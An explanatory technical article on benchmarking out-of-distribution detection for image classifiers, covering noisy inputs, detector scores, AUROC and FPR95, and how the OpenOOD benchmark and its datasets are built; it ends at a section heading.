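# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detection under noisy test inputs: why accuracy and detection scores can diverge

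## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what counts as a noisy input?

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising pictures that belong to none of those classes. It needs separate study because an ordinary classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes, even when none of them fits.

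Suppose a classifier has learned to name dogs, cats and horses, and is given a clean photograph of a dog, a grainy copy of that photograph, and a picture of a tapir. A good system names the clean dog and declines to name the tapir, perhaps passing it to a person. Most researchers want it to name the grainy dog too. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely cited benchmark for this task, hold that a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should recognise it. Researchers agree less as the grain gets heavier. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call the question of what counts as an outlier "highly subjective" for changes of this kind. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, accept that a medical system may reasonably refuse anything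 that departs from its training data.

Without out-of-distribution detection, a deployed model can make a confident guess on an unfamiliar input without anyone noticing. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a diagnostic model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a doctor. A system with a working detector can switch to a cautious fallback or defer to human judgment. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes these uses for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

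A classifier may recognize dogs accurately and still fail to reject a tapir, an animal it wasn't trained on. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that accuracy on the known classes did not reliably predict detection performance. A change in training that improves accuracy on grainy images may therefore leave detection unchanged or make it worse.

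### From a picture to a prediction

A neural network turns the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which summarise what its layers have picked up. A last layer then turns the features into one raw number per class, the logit. With $K$ classes and logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for a picture $x$, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

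$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest logit. If the logits for dog, cat and horse are 9, 4 and 1, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.993. Logits of 6, 1 and −2 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Several detectors are designed largely to use the information that softmax discards.

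Training adjusts the network to give the correct class a high probability on the labelled examples. A regulariser is any addition to training that constrains the model. Noise injection adds random noise to the training pictures, label smoothing replaces the target "100% dog" with something like "90% dog", and mixup trains on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

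### Semantic shift and covariate shift

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution of pictures, and in particular the same classes, as the classifier's training data. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the usual definitions of the two ways a test picture can depart from that distribution. Under covariate shift, the pictures change but the relation between picture and label stays the same: $P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x)$ but $P_{train}(y \mid x) = P_{test}(y \mid x)$. Under semantic shift, the test labels do not overlap with the training labels. The grainy dog is an example of covariate shift, and the tapir is an example of semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so a grainy tapir is shifted along both.

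A corruption is an artificial degradation of a test image, such as added noise or blur, applied at a stated type and severity. A noisy ID input is a corrupted image of a known class, which some papers call csID, for covariate-shifted ID. The formal definition also helps explain the disagreement over the very grainy dog. Covariate shift assumes that the correct label stays the same, but once grain hides most of the animal, even a person could not confidently label it a dog.

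The boundary of semantic shift can also be unclear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. It may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so a cat could be either a new class or an unusual example of an existing one. The answer depends on how general a category one takes the classifier to have learned, and the labels alone are not enough to decide that.

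### Three tasks with overlapping names

With these terms in place, three tasks come apart. OOD generalisation means classifying shifted pictures of known classes correctly. OOD detection means flagging pictures of new classes. Failure detection means flagging the pictures that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whatever the reason. The same picture can call for different treatment under each:

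| Picture | Classifier's output | OOD generalisation | OOD detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | dog | not tested | accept | accept |
| Clean dog | cat | not tested | accept | reject |
| Grainy dog | dog | success | accept | accept |
| Grainy dog | cat | error | accept | reject |
| Tapir | horse | not tested | reject | reject |

Failure detection and OOD detection disagree on the rows where the classifier labels a dog "cat". In failure detection, the correct verdict depends on the classifier's output. Jaeger and colleagues define a failure label that equals 1 when the predicted class differs from the true one and 0 otherwise. In OOD detection, the correct verdict depends only on where the image came from. A detector that flags the misclassified grainy dog is therefore right in failure detection and wrong in OOD detection.

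Jaeger and colleagues argue that most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses the wrong test. They say papers commonly justify OOD detection by the need to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then use a different test, one that rewards detectors for accepting misclassified inputs from known classes. When they compared methods on the same failure-detection benchmark, a plain softmax score performed best overall. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky reply in effect that detecting new classes is still worth measuring for its own sake, because a system meant to learn new categories must first detect them.

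Failure detection scores can also mislead when used to compare training methods. Each classifier makes its own mistakes, so each has a different set of failures to detect. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that lowers accuracy may add easily detected errors and so get a better detection score. OOD detection avoids this particular problem, because a tapir is OOD for every classifier that wasn't trained on tapirs.

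### "OOD" and "noise" each have two meanings

Many papers use "OOD" for any mismatch between training and test conditions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, explicitly includes changes in how a system observes its surroundings. Work on detection usually uses a narrower sense. In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026), an input is OOD when its label lies outside the set of training labels. A claim of better "OOD performance" can therefore mean that a model classifies more noisy images of known classes correctly, or that it rejects more images of unknown classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, distinguishes between the two. A paper that reports accuracy usually means generalisation, while one that reports the detection metrics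 defined below usually means detection. From here on, "OOD" refers to inputs from classes absent from training.

"Noise" is just as ambiguous. Input noise degrades the image at test time, while label noise is an error in the training data, such as a sharp photograph of a dog labelled "cat". Lee et al. (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tested their detector on networks whose training sets contained random labels, and they counted its resilience there as an advantage. That result gives no evidence about how the detector handles a grainy photograph of a dog. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same distinction, attributing mislabelling to how people curate a dataset and separating it from changes in the inputs.

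### The scores that detectors use

A detector gives every input a single familiarity score $S(x)$ and rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The detectors here are post-hoc: they work from an already trained classifier and leave its weights alone. Five scores recur in the literature. In the formulas, $h(x)$ is the feature vector from the layer before the logits, and the signs are such that a higher score always means a more familiar input. (Some papers flip the sign and speak of an anomaly score.)

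| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_k p_k(x)$ | how far the top class leads the others |
| Maximum logit (MLS) | $\max_k f_k(x)$ | the raw strength of the top class |
| Energy | $T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$ | the combined strength of all classes |
| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | $-\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$, with $z = h/\lVert h \rVert_2$ | closeness to the $k$-th nearest training picture |
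| Mahalanobis distance | $\max_c -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$ | closeness to the nearest class average |

MSP, MLS and the energy score are all computed from the logits. At temperature $T = 1$, the logarithm of MSP equals MLS minus the energy score. Liu et al. (2020) derive this identity in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* and explain that familiar inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. In the toy example above, logits of 9, 4, 1 and of 6, 1, −2 both give an MSP of 0.993, but their energy scores are about 9.0 and 6.0. Liu et al. show the same effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes. A CIFAR-10 image had an MSP of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while a photograph of a house number had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11.

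MSP also works less well when a classifier has many similar classes. The classifier then splits probability among several near-identical breeds or scenes, so even a familiar image gets a low maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit score (MLS) for this reason. On a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, MLS reached an average AUROC (a detection measure explained below) of 85.8%, against 76.0% for MSP. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the gap was 0.14 points.

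KNN and Mahalanobis distance use the features, one layer earlier. For the Mahalanobis score, Lee and colleagues compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, which gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. This assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption statistically in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and rejected it. Their KNN score makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training picture, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. Averaged over five OOD datasets, KNN wrongly accepted 29.15% of the OOD pictures and Mahalanobis 37.94%. On house numbers alone the order reversed, with 27.97% for KNN and 9.24% for Mahalanobis, so the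 method with the better average can do worse on a particular dataset.

None of the five directly measures whether an input comes from a new class. This is the central criticism that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make of the field in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, while feature-based scores measure how unusual the features are. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The case is deliberately hard, and the same scores do far better on many other datasets, but it shows why a detector's results depend on which features the network learns in training, which a regulariser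 can change.

### AUROC and FPR95

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input. For example, if three ID pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD pictures score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one ID and one OOD picture. The ID picture scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is five out of six, or about 83%. A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

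FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold $\lambda$ is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. Since 95% of three pictures is not a whole number, our example accepts all three ID pictures instead. The threshold can then be no higher than 0.6, so the OOD picture at 0.7 also passes, and the false positive rate is 50%. The threshold depends only on ID data, as Sun and colleagues note, so one can set it without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

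The two metrics can rank detectors differently. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of texture photographs, Liu and colleagues found that switching from MSP to energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID pictures because they determine its threshold.

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID pictures wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Treating ID inputs as positive instead leaves AUROC the same but generally changes FPR95. Neither metric reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 pictures in 10,000 show tapirs, a threshold that passes 95% of ID pictures still flags about 500 ordinary ones, so about 98% of the alarms are false even if the detector catches every tapir.

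### The 2016 baseline

This way of testing goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who trained a classifier on one dataset, mixed its test pictures with pictures from elsewhere, and reported how well a score separated the two groups. They proposed their score, MSP, as a baseline for later methods to beat. They treated error detection and OOD detection as separate problems and used MSP for both. On CIFAR-10, MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 93%, and it separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

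Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average confidence of 91%, so confidence is a poor guide on its own. It works as a detector only because real digits usually score even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel also asked later researchers to report the classifier's accuracy alongside detection results, since a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect precision-recall score for detecting its own errors.

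Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments used "OOD" in the broad sense. They mixed recordings with background noise from airports, trains and restaurants, and counted the noisy recordings as OOD although the spoken content was unchanged. When the noise more than doubled a recogniser's errors, MSP detected the noisy recordings almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 98% to 100%. On a different network, whose error rate rose only from 29.69% to 30.43%, AUROCs were between 68% and 94%, depending on the kind of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the weaker detection to the small loss of accuracy, but the two networks differed in design and task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of robustness. Under this broad definition, the lower AUROCs are a detection problem, but they are desirable for someone who wants the grainy dog accepted.

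## How is a standard OOD detection benchmark built?

After 2016, researchers kept Hendrycks and Gimpel's basic test, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but each group chose its own pictures. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern, so readers often could not compare one paper's scores with another's. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, specifies the images for training and testing, a separate set of images for tuning detectors, and the number of training runs. The four ID datasets in the standard version are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. They range from CIFAR-10, with ten classes of tiny pictures, to ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes of full-size photographs.

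### The images on each side of the test

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | about 1.2 million |
| ID test images | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Near-OOD sets | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | SSB-hard (49,000), NINCO (5,879) |
| Far-OOD sets | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | iNaturalist (10,000), Textures (5,640), OpenImage-O (17,632) |
| ID images for tuning | 1,000 | 5,000 |
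| OOD images for tuning | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
| Classifier | ResNet-18, three training runs | ResNet-50, one pretrained copy |

The far-OOD sizes for ImageNet-1K are the full dataset sizes listed in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026). The OpenImage-O total includes the 1,763 images that OpenOOD sets aside for tuning.

The ID test images come from the official CIFAR-10 test set and ImageNet-1K validation set. Zhang and colleagues leave ImageNet's training images unchanged, so anyone can use an existing pretrained network. For CIFAR-10, they train a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for 100 epochs with the ordinary classification loss.

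The benchmark then tests each OOD set separately against the same ID images and reports the average AUROC for the near group and for the far group. NINCO's 5,879 images therefore count as much as SSB-hard's 49,000. Lee and Kang found that averaging the two group scores, instead of weighting all datasets equally, changed overall CIFAR-100 results by more than one point of AUROC.

### Which sets are near and which are far

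For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort the OOD datasets into near and far groups by content. The near sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show particular objects, such as bottles and apples, much as CIFAR-10 shows aeroplanes and birds. The far sets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenery (Places365), and differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level image statistics. CIFAR-100 also works well as a near set because its pictures come from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10's, so the classes are almost the only difference a detector can use.

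ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes already cover a great range of subjects, so content is a poor guide to which OOD sets count as near. Zhang and colleagues instead ran existing detectors on every OOD set and put the two hardest, SSB-hard and NINCO, in the near group. SSB-hard contains 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, and NINCO is a small, hand-picked set. The easier sets are iNaturalist (pictures of plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (a varied selection of photographs).

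On ImageNet, near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection partly by construction, and the grouping depends on the detectors and networks of 2023. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger network, EVA02-L, with 21 post-hoc detectors. The best detector for each set wrongly accepted 16.9% of NINCO, a near set, and 21.2% of Textures, a far set. SSB-hard remained the hardest of the five sets, at 33.1%. Part of the reversal between NINCO and Textures may come from errors in Textures, which Rozumnyi and colleagues list among the datasets known to contain pictures of ImageNet-1K classes.

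### Known classes hidden in the OOD sets

Such errors are called contamination. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) distinguish two kinds. Categorical contamination occurs when an OOD class overlaps with an ID class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Incidental contamination occurs when an ID object happens to appear in an OOD image, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky. Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD test set, found more cases in older OOD sets. One includes the class "pastry dough", although ImageNet-1K has "dough". Another includes "basin", whose pictures often look just like those of ImageNet-1K's "lakeside".

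A detector that correctly accepts one of these pictures gets a worse score for it. Suppose a fraction $c$ of an OOD set really shows known classes, and the detector accepts these pictures at the usual rate of 95%. Then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = (1-c)\times\text{true FPR95} + 0.95\,c$$

With $c = 0.2$ and a true rate of 20%, the measured rate is 35%. With $c = 0.5$, even a perfect detector has a measured rate of 47.5%. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined the popular ImageNet test sets in 2023 and found that known classes accounted for more than half of the images in some of them. This contamination also distorted the ranking of detectors, since those that are best at recognising known classes are penalised the most.

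To avoid contamination by known classes, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 64 classes in which people checked every image. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with known classes. The ImageNet benchmark is only partly cleaned, because it uses NINCO alongside four older sets, all of which Rozumnyi and colleagues list as contaminated.

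The cleaner sets also have drawbacks. NINCO is small. Yang and colleagues warn that images from outside the ImageNet family may differ from ImageNet's in ways unrelated to class. Their ImageNet-OOD avoids this by taking 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, after about 26 hours of manual checking. However, many modern networks train on ImageNet-21K before they learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Krumpl and colleagues point out that such a network may already have seen similar images.

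In-distribution test sets can also contain OOD images. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,597 ImageNet-1K validation images that an earlier relabelling project had been unable to place in any of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 show something outside those classes, including a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". These images make up about 1.3% of the validation set, too few to change most benchmark scores by much. As an OOD test set, though, they are very hard. With EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 65.0% of them as in-distribution. This is unsurprising, because people had already checked each image when the dataset was made and accepted it as an example of a listed class.

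### Artefacts that gave the answer away

Older CIFAR benchmarks often used two OOD sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R (R for "resized"). These contain scene photographs and Tiny ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR's size, and the resizing left visible artefacts. A detector could therefore separate them from CIFAR by pixel patterns, regardless of what the pictures showed. Zhang and colleagues left both sets out because this makes detection trivial.

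This failure matters for noisy inputs because a detector that responds to damaged pixels would have done very well on LSUN-R but would also reject a grainy photograph of a dog.

Removing the obvious artefacts does not remove every difference between image sources, and even a small difference can change a detector's score. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in slightly on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still named it correctly, but the photograph's score fell by almost 40% in the ranking against ImageNet-OOD images. This happened with both ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large feature values, and ViM, which combines features with logits.

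### Keeping tuning data apart from test data

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score. Some early papers used the OOD test images to choose these settings. Zhang and colleagues cite the Mahalanobis detector of Lee et al. (2018) as an example. The resulting scores are too optimistic, because in deployment nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive.

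OpenOOD has separate images for tuning a detector, from both known and new classes. For CIFAR-10, the OOD tuning images come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test sets. The researcher tries each setting of the detector, keeps the one with the best AUROC on the tuning images, and uses it on all the test sets.

Some methods train the classifier on extra OOD images and teach it to be unsure about them. The classes in those images must not appear in the OOD test sets. Otherwise the network can learn to recognize the test classes during training, and the test becomes an ordinary classification problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD had this flaw. To fix it for CIFAR, they took the 1,000 ImageNet classes, removed the 200 in Tiny ImageNet and another 203 related to CIFAR, and trained on the remaining 597. They could not find a suitable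 set without overlap for ImageNet-1K, so that benchmark includes no such methods.

The 597 training classes are separate from the test classes but still resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, training on them raised near-OOD AUROC to 88.30%, the highest in the benchmark, but several methods that used no extra images did better on the far-OOD sets.

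The tuning images raise a similar worry, since they come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also serve as test sets. To measure the effect, Lee and Kang fitted detectors on half of an OOD dataset and scored them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on the other OOD datasets. The difference in scores shows how much a detector has learned to recognise a particular dataset. For a linear detector that uses the whole feature vector, AUROC fell from 98.91% to 91.65% on ImageNet and from 94.51% to 74.70% on CIFAR-100. But when they tuned a single constant on OpenOOD's tuning images, the scores changed by at most 0.02 points. OpenOOD's procedure is therefore safe for detectors with one setting, which include many post-hoc methods, but risky for detectors that learn many parameters from OOD images.

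### Repeated runs and typical scores

Two networks trained with the same recipe but different random starting points can give different detection scores. The first version of OpenOOD reported a single run, while version 1.5 reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs, except on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is 0.25 points for MSP on the near-OOD sets, but 15.51 points on the far-OOD sets for OpenGAN, a detector that trains an additional network. A single run of OpenGAN would therefore be a poor estimate of its average score.

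ImageNet-1K results for post-hoc detectors come from one public copy of ResNet-50 and have no such error bars. Lee and Kang reran six detectors on the same network. Four matched the published near-OOD scores to within 0.02 points, but three of those four scored about 0.67 points below the published results on the far-OOD sets, which Lee and Kang attribute to differences in the images in those sets. Gaps of less than a point between papers may therefore not reflect real differences between detectors.

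The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues report for ASH and the five scores from the previous section. ASH deletes most of the values in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
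| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ASH is the worst of the six detectors on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K. KNN ranks first on CIFAR-10 but second-last on ImageNet's near-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistently best detector among some 40 methods.

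A detector's score depends on the network as well as the dataset. On ImageNet-1K with Swin-T, a transformer network, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 45.37% for ASH, which is worse than guessing, and 82.48% for MSP. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop and suspect that most post-hoc detectors are suited to the convolutional networks, such as ResNets, that they were developed on.

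### Newer test sets and later releases

OpenOOD still has no version 2. Its latest release is v1.5, from June 2023, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's GitHub page from June 2026. The newest announcement on the leaderboard page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), is for the same version. Zhang and colleagues had planned to add object detection, image segmentation and language tasks in version 2. Contributors have kept adding detectors to the code, which is still widely used. For example, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tests on OpenOOD's released CIFAR networks, a medical benchmark and ICONIC-444.

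Krumpl and colleagues addressed contamination in ICONIC-444 while collecting the images, rather than taking photographs from the web and checking them afterwards. They bought pure batches of food and other materials and dropped them through an industrial sorting machine one class at a time, cleaning the machine between runs. A camera photographed each object once, in mid-air, against a blue background. The dataset has more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of them food.

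Four tasks use different parts of the food classes as ID data: 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, or 324 undamaged foods. The OOD images come in four grades:

- Near-OOD images show other foods.
- Far-OOD images show non-food objects such as glass and stones.
- Extreme-OOD images come from public datasets such as ImageNet and Places365.
- Synthetic-OOD images imitate camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors.

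The synthetic grade does not fully fit the definition of OOD used here, because some of its images are damaged pictures rather than pictures of a new class.

Krumpl and colleagues also argue for a stricter version of FPR95, called FPR99, in which the threshold accepts 99% of ID images. Under FPR95, a food sorter would throw away 5% of good produce, which is rarely acceptable. FPR99 needs many ID images because the lowest-scoring 1% set the threshold. They regard ICONIC-444 as the first dataset large enough for it, but the almond task has only about 2,700 ID test images, so about 27 of them set the threshold. In OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, 450 images would set it.

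Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc detectors with two kinds of network and three training runs each. GRAM, which looks for unusual correlations inside the network's intermediate layers, had the best average AUROC at 95.51%, although its AUROC on OpenOOD's near sets for CIFAR-10 is only 58.66%. They think the uniform pictures give the network tidier features, which helps detectors that use those features. Even so, GRAM accepted 54.59% of near-OOD images at the 99% setting. In the almond task, with the threshold at 95%, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets.

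### What the standard score leaves out

OpenOOD's standard benchmark uses the clean, original ID test images and adds no noise to the OOD images, so it doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting noisy images of known classes. Zhang and colleagues include noisy and otherwise altered images of known classes only in a separate full-spectrum version of the benchmark.

The main comparison of post-hoc detectors also uses a single training recipe for each ID dataset. This is sensible because every detector is applied to the same classifier, but it doesn't show how their ranking would change if the classifier were trained with noise injection or label smoothing. Zhang and colleagues report results for special training methods and image augmentations separately.

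Finally, the benchmark reports accuracy on the known classes separately from the detection scores. This hardly matters for post-hoc detectors, which leave the classifier's predictions unchanged and so all have the same accuracy of 95.06% on CIFAR-10. Methods that change training can improve detection while lowering accuracy. CSI, which trains the network to tell altered copies of images apart, reaches a near-OOD AUROC of 89.51% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.03% for the MSP baseline, but its accuracy is only 91.16%. On 9,000 test images, that is about 350 more wrong labels than the standard classifier makes. AUROC doesn't account for these errors, since a dog labelled "cat" is still treated as an ID image like any other.

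## Where do noisy images go in the test, and how much do scores change?

The standard benchmark contains no noisy images, so anyone testing a detector on a noisy photograph of a dog must first decide whether the detector should accept it. Researchers have handled this in five ways. Some show the detector images of pure noise and expect it to reject them. Some add noise to pictures of known classes and expect the detector to accept all of them, to reject all of them, or to accept only those that the classifier names correctly. Others add noise to both known and new classes. The same network outputs can score well under one scheme and badly under another.

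### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Many of these tests use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It contains 75 corrupted copies of each ImageNet validation image, covering 15 types of corruption at five severity levels. Each copy keeps the original image's label. CIFAR-10-C applies the same procedure to the CIFAR-10 test images.

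| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, and impulse noise turns random pixels black or white. Gaussian noise is the simplest to write down. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each pixel value $x$ becomes

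$$\tilde{x} = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; x + \sigma\varepsilon)\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the severity of the noise. From severity 1 to severity 5, it rises from 0.08 to 0.38 in ImageNet-C and from 0.04 to 0.10 in CIFAR-10-C. For ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues chose five levels from 0.01 to 0.1. The highest level in ImageNet-C is therefore almost four times as noisy as in the other two tests, although the same $\sigma$ degrades small images more than large ones.

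For OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 images at random from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, or about 133 images for each. Only three of the 15 corruption types are noise in the everyday sense, so about 2,000 of the images are grainy. The rest are blurred, foggy, compressed and so on.

### One set of scores, several results

A small example shows how much the labelling of noisy images matters. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to more familiar images. It scores three clean images of known classes 9, 8 and 7, three noisy images of known classes 6, 5 and 3, and three images of a new class 4, 2 and 1. A regulariser then raises the noisy images' scores to 8.5, 7.5 and 6.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

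| What the test expects for noisy pictures | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard test, no noisy pictures) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accept them (full-spectrum test) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Reject them, along with the new class | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reject them, with no new class in the test | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The full-spectrum test compares six known pictures with three new ones, which makes 18 pairs. Before the change, the detector gets one pair wrong (the noisy 3 against the new 4), so the AUROC is 17/18. Afterwards it gets none wrong, so the AUROC is 1.

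When the detector is supposed to reject noisy pictures, they count as OOD. Before the change, all three clean pictures score higher than everything else. After it, the clean picture with a score of 8 ranks below the noisy one at 8.5, and the clean picture with a score of 7 ranks below the noisy ones at 8.5 and 7.5. That makes three wrongly ordered pairs out of 18 if the new class also counts as OOD, or three out of nine if only the noisy pictures do.

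With the regulariser, noisy images of known classes get almost the same detection scores as clean ones, which is what most people who train for robustness want. A paper that counts noisy images as OOD would report a large loss in OOD detection, while the standard benchmark would show no change.

### Pure noise as an unfamiliar input

Images of random pixels cause the least disagreement because they show no class. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier on such images in 2016. Noise images are also easy to make, so some researchers use them to tune detectors.

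Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used pure noise to tune a detector called PLF. PLF passes each value in the network's feature layer through a function made of three straight segments, which can suppress small values and flatten large ones, and then computes the energy score. They chose the function's shape by comparing ImageNet validation images with images whose pixels they drew from a normal distribution. On a ResNet-50, PLF accepted 35.82% of images across eight OOD datasets at the 95% setting, against 60.97% for the plain energy score. Pure noise can thus be a useful substitute for unfamiliar photographs during tuning. However, the procedure includes no noisy pictures of known classes, so it can't penalise settings that also reject them.

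Some detectors are worse at rejecting broken images than near-OOD foods. The synthetic-OOD images in ICONIC-444 come in 25 types, with 500 images of each. The energy score averaged an AUROC of 69.28% on them, compared with 77.59% on the near-OOD foods. MSP was also slightly worse on the synthetic images, at 77.65% against 79.90%. GRAM detected the synthetic images almost perfectly, at 99.88%.

Part of the difficulty is that the synthetic group also contains pictures in which the object is still visible. Krumpl and colleagues found that images with swapped colour channels lie close to the known classes in the network's features. A person would probably still recognise an almond with its colours swapped, so scoring rejection as the correct response assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether noisy images should be rejected.

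With enough noise, a picture of a known class becomes pure noise. In a separate experiment, Mondal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet validation images at five strengths and counted all the noisy images as OOD. On the scale from 0 to 1 used above, their $\sigma$ ran from about 0.1, where most objects are easy to recognise, to 1.0, where the noise's standard deviation equals the whole range of pixel values. The formula has no threshold at which the object disappears, so researchers have to choose where to put the boundary between the two kinds of test.

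### Counting noisy pictures as known: the full-spectrum test

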